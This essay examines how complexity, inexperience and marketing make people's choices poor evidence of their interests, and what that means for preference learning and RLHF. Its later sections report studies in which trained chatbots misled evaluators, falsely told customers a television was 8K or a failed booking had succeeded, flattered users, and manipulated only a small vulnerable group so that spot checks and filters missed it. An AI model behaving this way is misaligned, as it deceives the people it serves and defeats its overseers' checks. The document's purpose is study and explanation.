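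Part of the disagreement may arise because nearly all the experiments compare just one small set of options with one large one. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options and then falls, and that the peak varies by situation. If the peak is at 12 options, comparing 6 with 12 will show that more choice is better, comparing 12 with 30 will show that it is worse, and comparing 6 with 24 may show no difference. Their mathematical analysis and simulations indicate that the published results are likely to conflict in the way they do only if there is such a peak and its position varies. People who know the products well can consider more of them before it becomes a burden, so their satisfaction should peak at a larger number of options.

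Dean and colleagues think the usual test is also too weak. A shopper choosing from 24 jams is more likely to find one she likes than a shopper choosing from 6, so without overload, purchases should rise. If each jam appealed to 2 percent of shoppers independently, about 11 percent would buy from the small table and 38 percent from the large one. If overload put off half of those extra buyers, the large table would still sell to more shoppers than the small one, and the usual test would miss the effect.

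In one experiment, researchers knew the right answer to each choice. Each of 1,832 online participants made ten choices, one of which the researchers picked at random and paid out. The default was always worth 7 points, or $3.50, and appeared as the single word "seven". Every other option was a sum written out in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two". Only two of the twelve sums beat the default, at 8 and 10 points. When participants saw the default and just one of these better sums, 9 or 10 percent kept the default, compared with 22.3 percent when they saw it with all twelve sums.

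Adding options made people more likely to settle for the $3.50 default, and the researchers found signs of the same effect with only three options on the screen. The conventional test, which compares the full set with one smaller set, would probably have missed the effect. Only 15 of the 78 smaller sets had a significantly lower share of default choices than the full set, so a researcher who picked one at random would have found overload 19 percent of the time.

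The participants who kept the default may have chosen reasonably, given the effort of comparing the options. The best sum was worth $1.50 more, and each choice had a one-in-ten chance of counting, so they gave up 15 cents on average and avoided reading twelve sums. But a learner that took their choice at face value would infer that they prefer $3.50 to $5.

### Shoppers who never look

*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on overload, which varied the number of products in recommendation messages and covered 1.6 million consumers on the Chinese shopping platforms Tmall and Taobao. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, when a customer asked a seller about a product but bought nothing within five minutes, the platform sent a message showing that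 product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Customers were most likely to buy when the message showed two products. They were less likely to buy when it showed three or four, and this decline was steeper for expensive items. Overload was less of a problem for clothing than for electronics or beauty products.

As much as 64 percent of the decline came from customers who did not click on any of the products. A recommender system that learns from clicks will record that such a customer passed over four items, when she may not have considered any of them. The experiment shows that a longer list can reduce purchases, but not that customers were worse off, since some may have saved money on things they did not need.

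The researchers suggest that customers held back because they expected to regret a wrong choice. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) gives a mathematical account of how that could happen. It considers a person who wants to minimize her greatest possible regret when inspecting each option takes effort. She fears that one option is far better than the rest and that she will spend her effort inspecting the others. Each added option is another that could be the best one, so she becomes less willing to start. If the options all look alike and there are enough of them, she does not search at all. The model implies that a platform can get her started by recommending one option or making it easier to inspect, but her choice will then partly reflect which option the platform favored.

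### Difficulty that looks like a taste for risk

Complexity may also affect choices with only one or two options. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber use "cognitive uncertainty" to mean a person's doubt about whether she has worked out the right answer to a decision problem. They measure it by asking people how sure they are of the choice they have just made. They theorize that unsure people stay closer to some intermediate answer, and so respond too little to the details of the problem.

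Uncertainty about an option's value could look like a preference. A lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, and one with a 90 percent chance is worth $22.50. Suppose someone who is indifferent to risk is unsure how to value the tickets, and moves each answer a fifth of the way towards the midpoint of $12.50. She will offer $4.50 for the first ticket and $20.50 for the second. A learner that treats her offers as accurate valuations will infer that she enjoys long shots and dislikes a small chance of missing out.

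People do tend to value lotteries this way. The pattern is part of prospect theory, an influential account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. As the research blog Data Colada notes, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated such patterns, so the dispute is over what causes them.

In an experiment published in 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea asked participants to value lotteries, such as a 10 percent chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10 percent of $25 for certain. That mirror pays $2.50, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. Yet participants overvalued and undervalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. Oprea took this as evidence that much of what looks like a preference about risk comes from the difficulty of working out the value of something from its parts.

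In their comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Banki and colleagues (2025) re-analysed Oprea's data and attributed the close match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing experiment. The match came from the 75 percent of participants who had made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants often preferred options that were worse in every respect, at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies. The abstract of a revised version, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, adds that participants who probably understood the task valued the mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid out and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Risk itself seems to matter, at least for these participants.

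Oprea replied that some of the criticisms refute claims he had not made and does not need for his argument. In a shorter reply to Data Colada, he also denied that his paper was an attempt to replace prospect theory with complexity. He wrote that prospect theory describes a pattern of behaviour, and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what causes it.

The re-analysis weakens the case that ordinary risk attitudes are mostly confusion, but it also shows how easily confusion can produce choices that look like them. Three quarters of the participants had misunderstood something, yet their answers still formed a regular pattern that a learner could fit with a reward function. A learner that has the choices but not the comprehension questions cannot separate those participants from the rest. Researchers have raised a similar possibility about choices that seem impatient.

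### Two options of equal value

In the experiment by Dean and colleagues, one of the sums, "nine minus eight plus two plus four", was worth 7 points, the same as the default, "seven". When participants saw only these two options, 212 out of 221 chose the default. With β = 1, a learner would score the default higher than the sum by ln(212 / 9), or about 3.16, even though both pay $3.50. Participants who skipped the addition lost nothing, though they could have known that only by doing it. The default was also at the top of the screen and already selected, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to complexity.

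Noise alone can produce a gap of this kind, even if nobody avoids complicated options. Take an invented case with two insurance policies, X and Y, that are equally good for a customer. Both are worth 2 more to her than a third policy, Z. The terms of X and Z are short and clear, so β is 1 when she compares them. Y has forty pages of conditions, and β falls to 0.25 when she compares it with Z. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will find the following:

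| Comparison | True difference | Share choosing the first policy | Difference inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Z | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Y against Z | 2 | 62% | 0.5 |
| X against Y | 0 | 50% | 0 |

If the learner has only the first two comparisons, it will score X 1.5 higher than Y and predict that 82 percent of customers would choose X over Y. This treats the difficulty of reading Y as a dislike of Y. If the conditions were so confusing that customers chose between Y and Z at random, the learner would infer that they were indifferent and treat Y as no better than Z, which is much worse for them.

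The third comparison contradicts that estimate, because X cannot be 1.5 better than Y if customers choose between them evenly. A learner with one fixed β cannot fit all three comparisons exactly, so its estimates are a compromise. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives X a score of about 1.3 and Y about 0.9, with Z at zero.

A learner that allows β to vary with the difficulty of the comparison can do better. An even split between X and Y implies that they have the same value at any β above zero. The first comparison gives X a value of 2, so Y is also worth 2, and the 62 percent share in the second comparison then implies a β of 0.25. This works only if the customer's errors are random. If she avoids long contracts on principle, the split between X and Y will not be even, and the learner will again attribute her reluctance to read to the policies themselves.

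Uncertainty of the kind that Enke and Graeber describe would also pull valuations towards an average. Suppose policies are worth zero on average and an unsure customer moves her valuation of a complicated one halfway towards that average. She will treat a policy worth 2 as if it were worth 1, and one worth −2 as if it were worth −1. The learner would then underrate good complicated policies and overrate bad ones, so a single penalty for complexity could not correct both errors.

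### Raters who cannot check the answer

People who rate a chatbot's answers face the same difficulty when the answers are long or technical. Annotators who must pick one of two responses cannot put off the choice, so complexity will appear in their ratings as bias or noise. Suppose annotators compare a correct answer with an incorrect one. If the answers are short and 90 percent pick the correct one, a reward model with β = 1 will score it 2.20 higher. If the answers are long computer programs and only 60 percent pick the correct one, the difference will be 0.41. The reward model will give correctness less weight in programming only because annotators find it harder to recognize there.

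At 60 percent the correct answer still scores higher. But RLHF trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well, and some incorrect answers are harder to catch than others. If the chatbot produces many flawed programs, annotators will tend to reject those with obvious faults and approve some with hidden ones. Training on their ratings could then make hidden faults more common, even if each annotator's errors were close to random at the start.

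Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. They had models answer questions about long passages of text and solve programming problems. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and compared these judgments with the known solutions. RLHF made the models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but it did not make the answers more accurate. The rate at which people approved incorrect answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems.

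Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. For the reading questions, the reward function came from data collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers. The size of the increase is specific to the models of 2024 and to evaluators with limited time, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors. But the increase happened because checking an answer took longer than the evaluators had, and that gap grows when models take on harder tasks unless evaluators get more help.

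A developer can measure the problem by giving a random group of annotators more time, or by including some answers she knows to be wrong. She can also ask annotators how sure they are and assume a lower β for the comparisons they found hard. This would help when annotators know they are unsure, because training would no longer treat a split caused by uncertainty as a weak preference, but it would not help when an answer is wrong and convincing, because the annotator who approves it may feel sure.

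## Limited experience: judging before the result is known

Extra time does little for an evaluator when the value of an answer depends on something that has not happened yet, such as how well a recommended laptop will suit her. It does help her catch more errors in a computer program, because everything she needs to check is already in front of her. People usually get better at judgments about the future by seeing how earlier ones turned out. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a child who learns about hot food by burning his mouth rather than from lectures. When the result comes late or never, people can keep making the same mistake, and a preference learner will treat the mistake as a preference.

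### Credit card fees

Credit card holders get quick feedback. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (2013), Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank every month from 2002 to 2004. They recorded fees for paying late, exceeding the credit limit and withdrawing cash. A late payment cost $30 or $35. New holders paid about $14 a month in these fees, and the amount fell by about 75 percent over the first four years. The share who paid a late fee in a given month fell from about 27 percent to 7 percent.

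Credit card holders who had just paid a late fee were 40 percent less likely than average to pay one the next month. Beshears and colleagues, who relied on an earlier draft of the study, reported a drop of one third.

A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 would estimate the utility of paying late, relative to paying on time, at ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −0.99 for new holders and ln(0.07 / 0.93) ≈ −2.59 for holders with four years' experience. It would infer that people come to dislike late fees more as they gain experience, although the fees stayed the same.

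A new cardholder might pay a late fee because she did not know about it or lost track of the due date. Paying it once would then teach her to avoid it. Or she might think $30 a fair price for paying her bill when it suits her. If that were the usual reason, cardholders would keep paying late for as long as their circumstances and the fee did not change. Beshears and colleagues therefore take the decline in late fees as evidence that most of the early ones were mistakes, and they regard the habits of experienced cardholders as the better guide to what people want.

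This argument works only if cardholders' circumstances did not improve as their accounts aged. Agarwal and colleagues found no matching trend in credit scores or spending, so new cardholders do not seem to have been in unusual financial trouble. People also kept using their cards after paying a fee. The results barely changed when the researchers kept only accounts active for all 36 months, so the decline did not come from careless customers leaving. After a late fee, cardholders were especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early, as one would expect if they had learned from it. But the researchers could not observe what anyone knew or was thinking about, and they call their findings "suggestive correlations".

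People also forget what they learn from paying a fee. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect shrinks by 10 to 20 percent a month, which would leave between 7 and 28 percent of it after a year. People with higher incomes learned about twice as fast as people with lower incomes and forgot more slowly. A learner that studied only experienced customers would therefore still mix people who had just paid a fee with people who had not paid one for years. It would also get a more accurate picture of richer customers than of poorer ones.

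### The discovered preference hypothesis

The economist Charles Plott proposed a general account of this kind of learning, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have coherent preferences all along, but need practice and something at stake to find out which choices satisfy them. Beshears and colleagues summarise it in three stages. At first, people's choices are noisy and error-prone. Then the choices become systematic, but people do not yet fully understand the strategic situation. Finally, the choices become stable and strategically rational. A newcomer to auctions, for example, might bid erratically, then adopt a rule of thumb such as always starting low, and eventually take account of what the other bidders will do.

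If Plott is right, a learner can make a lot of progress by giving more weight to experienced people's choices. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any odd choice on a lack of practice. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, note that it seems to protect the standard theory of choice under risk from contrary evidence, and work out what experiments should find if it is true. With Graham Loomes, they tested the hypothesis by having people repeat the same tasks for real money. Sugden (2024) reports in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that violations of the standard theory often persisted.

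Choices can also become stable without revealing a preference that existed beforehand. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, asked 200 students how much money they would want for drinking a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink. He chose the mixture because nobody knew a market price for it. After tasting a sample, the students traded for six rounds in randomly assigned groups of five or seven. In each round, the group's middle bid became the price, and everyone who had asked for less drank 60 millilitres and received that price.

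The price gave a student no information about how unpleasant she would find the drink. Yet over the six rounds, students' bids moved towards the price in their own group. In the first round, differences between groups accounted for 17 percent of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth, they accounted for 57 percent. A learner that trusted only the final round would infer that the groups had different tastes, although they differed only in the prices they had seen.

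Tufano mentions another experiment that found no significant pull towards the market price, and other research in which repeated trading removed anomalies. His own experiment used an odd product that few people can have had a price in mind for. A late fee, by contrast, is a plain loss of money, and a holder who has noticed it hardly needs other people's reactions to know that she would rather not pay. Experience is therefore probably a better guide when people know what they want and need to learn how to get it than when they have to work out how much they want something.

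Kahneman objected that Plott treats rational choices as if they needed no explanation and brings in psychology only for the errors. Sugden recounts Kahneman's example that people overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge how far away things are. The same cue helps them judge correctly in clear air, so a good theory has to explain both the errors and the correct judgments. A behavioural model that allows for bias in beginners but not in experts makes this mistake, because experts may be using the same shortcuts in situations where these happen to work.

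How much people learn also depends on which experiences they get. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who revises her estimate of what she likes after each experience, and finds that more experience does not necessarily bring that estimate closer to the truth. If a music service always plays two artists together, for example, she can learn whether she enjoys the pair but not which artist she would rather hear alone. Shops and platforms often choose these combinations, so a company that learns from a customer's choices may also have determined how much she could learn about her own tastes before she chose.

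### Saving for retirement

A worker who saves too little may not find out for 30 years, and by then she cannot go back and save more. She could learn from older people's experience, but Beshears and colleagues point out that every generation faces different financial circumstances, so it is unclear how much of that experience applies to her.

She also has to predict what she will need. Beshears and colleagues cite official forecasts that American health care spending would grow by 7.2 percent a year from 2005 to 2015, much faster than the economy. A household that saved little in those years may have known this and cared more about the present, or it may have cared a great deal about its old age and not known how much medical treatment would cost. A learner that assumes people forecast correctly will choose the first explanation, and nothing in the household's savings record would show that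 this is wrong.

People respond much less to other people's misfortunes than to their own. When the American companies Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in the early 2000s, their employees lost much of their retirement money because it was in company stock. Beshears and colleagues report that workers at other American companies did little to reduce their holdings of their employers' stock. A learner would probably take this as strong evidence that the workers preferred to keep the stock, since they had received a very public warning. But workers tend to underestimate the risk of their employer's stock, so many may have thought the warning did not apply to their own company. Others may have understood the risk all along and accepted it, in which case they had no reason to react.

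Personal experience can make this mistake worse. Most companies do not go bankrupt in any given year, so most workers who hold their employer's stock will see nothing go wrong and may conclude that the stock is safe. People do seem to respond to disasters close to home. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which the share of people with flood insurance rose by 9 percentage points the year after a flood, then slowly declined to its earlier level over the next eight years.

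### Rating advice before taking it

People usually rate a chatbot's answers right after reading them. If someone has asked which television to buy, her rating depends on how well she expects the purchase to turn out. An annotator who rates other people's conversations may judge thousands of answers without learning what happened after any of them, so the practice may not make her better at telling good advice from bad.

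Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives a chatbot in training a reason to make people too optimistic. They define a person's utility as the sum of how well things go at each step after the conversation, with later steps counting for less:

U = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the benefits at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. They then distinguish two estimates of U. The foresight value is the utility a person should expect if what she believes after the conversation is true. The hindsight value is the utility she should expect according to a separate model of the world, which does not rely on what the chatbot told her. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by giving her better advice or a rosier picture. A rosier picture can affect the hindsight value only through what she does next.

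In an invented example, a customer needs an 8K television, but none of those on sale is 8K. A suitable television would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. One chatbot tells her the truth, and she leaves without buying. Another claims that one of the televisions is 8K, and she buys it, 90 percent sure that the claim is true. The second conversation has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a hindsight value of −1. With β = 1, raters will prefer the dishonest chatbot 69 percent of the time if they judge by what they expect, and 27 percent of the time if they know how the purchase turned out.

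In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes of a chatbot's advice, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and exposing people to the results of bad advice could harm them. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model checks whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. The evaluator compares two such episodes knowing these results, and training is then much like ordinary RLHF.

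Liang and colleagues also prove that showing evaluators more of the future brings their judgments closer to the person's full utility. If the evaluator sees N steps ahead, what she misses can change the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the best and worst possible benefit in one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when she sees nothing beyond the conversation, about 3.1 at 10 steps and about 0.05 at 50. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational about whatever she has seen, so it covers errors of prediction but not errors in judging the past.

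### The shopping experiments

The researchers built three tasks in which a chatbot advises a customer on products, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation covers three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot has the full list, which leaves some features unspecified, so the customer has to ask about the options. She has one firm requirement, and in some versions she also wants the lowest price.

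A shopper's utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that fails her requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. If she needs an 8K television and two are available, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and the second about 0.77.

The chatbots were two small models by Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes. For each task the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback about shopping, satisfaction rose to an average of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to an average of −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1, at least 71 percent of the customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in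 the restaurant and course tasks.

After training with hindsight, satisfaction averaged only 0.41, but utility rose from −0.71 to 0.18, still far from the score of 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Training only on shopping also affected how truthful the models were on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

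Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

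| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who had only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Among people who used the first one, satisfaction at the end of the conversation did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

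The participants were not spending their own money, and they found out within minutes whether a product met a requirement the researchers had given them. The experiment therefore shows that people change their ratings when they learn that a chatbot has misinformed them, but not how they would have felt after living with the television for a year.

### What hindsight can miss

Most of the training used a language model's judgments in place of people's. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 10 shopping scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated judge every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten about 6 percent of the time. Purchases with one firm requirement are also easy to judge, since most people will agree that a television without 8K is wrong for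 a customer who needs it.

The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024 and are very small by today's standards. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as models get better at predicting outcomes. Better models may also be more convincing when wrong, and the experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

Simulated outcomes can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the chatbot cannot improve the simulated result by persuasion. When they used the small chatbot's own underlying model to simulate outcomes, utility still reached 0.12. But a chatbot could learn to recommend whatever the simulation overrates. These tasks use a list of features to determine whether a purchase was suitable, and no such list exists for a decision such as whether to change careers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long-term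 consequences.

Even accurate outcomes can mislead if each evaluator sees only one. If an investment has a 95 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 percent chance of losing 50, it loses 1.55 on average, so it is worse than doing nothing. But if each evaluator sees one outcome and compares it with doing nothing, about 69 percent will prefer the investment at β = 1, and the learner will score it 0.82 higher than doing nothing. Most of these evaluators have seen only the good result, like workers whose employer has never been in trouble.

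Evaluators also tend not to see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have learned afterwards that the racks were adjustable, but not that she had paid $180 too much. The researchers also tested a version of the method that reveals the facts about every option, which would expose the omission, but real customers rarely get that much information.

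People's memories of their own choices are also biased. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less. This happens most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they often are when someone asks for advice. A developer who asked real users a month later whether they were happy with a purchase would avoid the errors of a simulation, but the answers might be too favourable to the product the chatbot recommended. She could reduce the problem by randomly varying the recommendation between products that seemed equally suitable. If choosing a product raised its rating by about the same amount for each one, the difference between the ratings would still show which product served people better.

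## Marketing and persuasion: choices shaped by an interested party

The chatbot that mentioned only the $950 dishwasher had nothing to gain from the customer's extra $180, but a shop would have gained from it. Complexity and inexperience can cause errors in any direction, but a seller has a reason to push those errors towards a purchase. Beshears and colleagues introduce third-party marketing with the example of Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to pay him for the privilege of painting a fence in Mark Twain's novel.

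A seller can change what people choose by informing them, misleading them or changing what they enjoy. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose running shoe A over shoe B, and three quarters do so after an advertising campaign for A. A learner that models the customers as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 would score the shoes equally before the campaign and score A 1.10 higher afterwards. If the campaign truthfully told customers that A lasts twice as long, the later choices are better evidence of their interests, but if the claim was false, the earlier choices are better evidence. If the campaign instead linked A with an admired runner, so that customers now enjoy wearing it more, both sets of choices may accurately reflect what they liked at the time. The sales figures are identical in all three cases, so to tell them apart the learner would need to know whether the claim was true and whether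 the customers' enjoyment changed.

### Paying more for the same fund

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies. Funds that track it hold nearly the same shares and earn nearly the same return before fees, yet the highest fees are about ten times the lowest. Beshears and colleagues say that differences in customer service cannot explain this range, and attribute investors' willingness to pay high fees partly to marketing and branding. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) calculate that retail investors in these funds paid $206 million more in running costs in 2007 than they would have in the cheapest fund, an excess equal to 58 percent of all the running costs they paid.

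The fund industry answered that the funds come with different services, such as financial advice. To test this, Choi and colleagues asked 730 Harvard staff, MBA students and college students to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real S&P 500 funds. Each staff member received whatever the portfolio gained in a month, and one randomly chosen student received a year's gain. Because the researchers handled the investments, participants got no services from the fund companies, and their best choice was to put everything in the cheapest fund. For a staff member, the cheapest fund was worth $94 more than the most expensive.

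Some participants received only the funds' prospectuses, and others also got a one-page summary of the fees:

| | Staff | MBAs | College students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee in the cheapest fund | $255 | $309 | $309 |
| Average fee if choosing at random | $431 | $443 | $443 |
| Average fee with prospectuses only | $456 | $421 | $431 |
| Average fee with the fee summary | $432 | $366 | $410 |
| Chose only the cheapest fund, prospectuses only | 3% | 6% | 0% |
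| Chose only the cheapest fund, with the fee summary | 9% | 19% | 10% |

The staff did slightly worse with the prospectuses than if they had chosen at random. They put 38 percent of their money in the most expensive fund and about half as much in the cheapest. A learner that treated each dollar as a choice would score the most expensive fund about 0.7 higher than the cheapest, although its only relevant difference from the others was its higher cost.

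Many participants chose funds because of their high past returns. The funds had started at different times, so their average returns since launch mostly reflected the level of the stock market when each one opened. Choi and colleagues had deliberately picked funds so that those with higher fees tended to have higher average returns since launch. A sheet highlighting these returns, as some fund advertising does, raised the average fee paid by college students by $55. The MBAs' average rose by $19, which could be chance, and the staff's did not rise, perhaps because they had already found the figures in the prospectuses. Advertisers can therefore mislead people with accurate information, since everything on the sheet was true.

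The experiment shows that even well-educated people make a mistake that a seller could exploit, and financial advisers who earn more from expensive funds have a reason to exploit it. The experiment does not show how much of the $206 million was due to marketing. Nobody tried to sell the participants anything, and those with only the prospectuses ranked brand recognition no higher than sixth among eleven reasons for their choice.

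Participants had some idea that they were choosing badly. The MBAs who were very confident in their decision paid $356 in fees on average, compared with $439 for those who were not at all confident. Fees generally fell as confidence rose in the other groups too, although the few college students who were very confident paid more than some of the less confident ones. A learner could therefore give less weight to choices that people doubt. Those doubts would not show what people should have chosen, however, and as Choi and colleagues point out, the investors themselves may not know.

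### Cola with and without the label

People buy index funds for a financial return, so it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. Beshears and colleagues contrast this with someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind taste test but buys Coke. Advertising has linked Coke with family, friends and small-town America, and she may feel good when she drinks it from a Coke bottle. If so, they suggest that her purchase might not be a problem.

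Suppose that without labels she would rate Pepsi at 5 and Coke at 4, and that the Coke bottle adds 2 to her enjoyment. A learner with data from blind tastings would score Pepsi 1 higher, and a learner with her shopping receipts would score Coke 1 higher. Both could be right, because the first scores the liquid and the second scores the whole product. A robot that stocks her fridge should buy Coke, while a café that serves cola in plain glasses should pour her Pepsi.

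The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave a general defence of such purchases in 1993. They treated an advertisement as a good that makes the advertised product more valuable to the buyer, much as snow makes skis more valuable. On this view, the cola drinker always preferred a drink with pleasant associations to one without, and the advertising supplied the associations without changing her underlying tastes. If so, her choice of Coke is good evidence of her interests.

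One objection is that this argument could excuse almost any purchase. Someone could say that an investor enjoys owning a fund with an impressive history, just as the drinker enjoys the bottle. But participants in the fund experiment received only money, so enjoying a fund's reputation could hardly make up for its fees. Beshears and colleagues also doubt that a brand preference deserves weight when it leads clients into an investment that is simply worse than another on offer.

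In less clear cases, an observer could check whether people keep the preference once they have accurate information. The drinker may enjoy her Coke just as much after learning the result of her blind test, but an investor who learns that two funds hold the same shares would presumably want the cheaper one. This check works only if people understand what they are told. Choi and colleagues gave some staff a page explaining that all S&P 500 funds try to match the same index, but the page did not say that the cheapest fund was therefore the best. The average fee fell by only $15, which could be due to chance.

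Even if Becker and Murphy are right about how advertising works, a learner that can recover only differences in value cannot distinguish a campaign that people enjoy from one that makes them worse off. In the example above, advertising raised the value of Coke from 4 to 6, so the drinker gained by switching from Pepsi, which was worth 5 to her. Suppose the campaign instead made Pepsi drinkers feel unfashionable, leaving Coke at 4 and lowering Pepsi to 3. She would again prefer Coke by 1, and with β = 1 she would choose it 73 percent of the time in both cases. But her best option would be worth 4 instead of 5, so the campaign would have made her worse off. Becker and Murphy's theory allows for such advertisements, which people would rather not have seen.

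### When the learner is also the persuader

A drinks company is usually separate from the researcher who studies its customers. A chatbot trained on its users' approval fills both roles, because its conversations with users can influence what they like and also provide the evidence of it.

When developers reward an AI system for answers that people approve of, training tends to favour persuasion. Approval depends on how good an answer is, but also on the person's beliefs, mood and tastes, all of which the answer can affect. Training makes answers that earn more approval more likely, whatever the reason for the approval. If a compliment raises approval as much as a correction would, training reinforces both equally, and the system can give a compliment even when a question is too hard for it to give a better answer. Training can favour persuasion without anyone intending it and without the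 system planning to manipulate anyone.

AI researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic one rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return, but they were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Some conflicts may not be worth repairing, but the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so its users had less information when deciding what to do.

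Hindsight ratings of the kind Liang and colleagues simulated would expose a false claim about a television. They are less help when the system has changed what the person wants, because she will judge the outcome by her new preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Most training methods assume that a person has a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The total score over several rounds is then

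U = Σ R_θ(aₜ)

where aₜ is what the system does in round t. The designer has to choose whose judgment, or which θ, to use in each round.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score this at −100. Once he has seen some he becomes a believer and scores it at +100, and he returns to his original views if the system stops. Suppose that showing him nothing scores zero while he holds his original views. Over three rounds, the totals are:

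| Whose judgment counts | Conspiracies in every round | No conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | +100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end | +300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is closest to the last row, because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them. Flattery, a confident tone and omissions can all make that judgment more favorable. Using Bob's initial judgment would protect him here, but if he already believed in conspiracies when training began, it would keep him from changing his mind.

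Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One cautious option accepts only behaviour that every possible version of Bob would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, which in this example leaves only doing nothing. We cannot tell from the numbers alone which version of Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable. If the same numbers described a child who hates music lessons at first and later loves them, many people would side with the later self.

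### Training on users' feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training leads to this kind of influence. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a decision or answers about politics. The model learned harmful ways to earn approval, such as telling users that a failed booking had succeeded or supporting plans that would hurt the user.

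In the emotional support conversations, the researchers also tested a case where only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from cues and behaved normally with the rest. Someone who checked 50 conversations at random would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the affected users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change. Adding safety training did not help much, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

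The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and they describe some of the situations as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common such users are. Users who cannot see that a booking has failed are a more ordinary case, because anyone might thank a chatbot for a booking it only claimed to have made.

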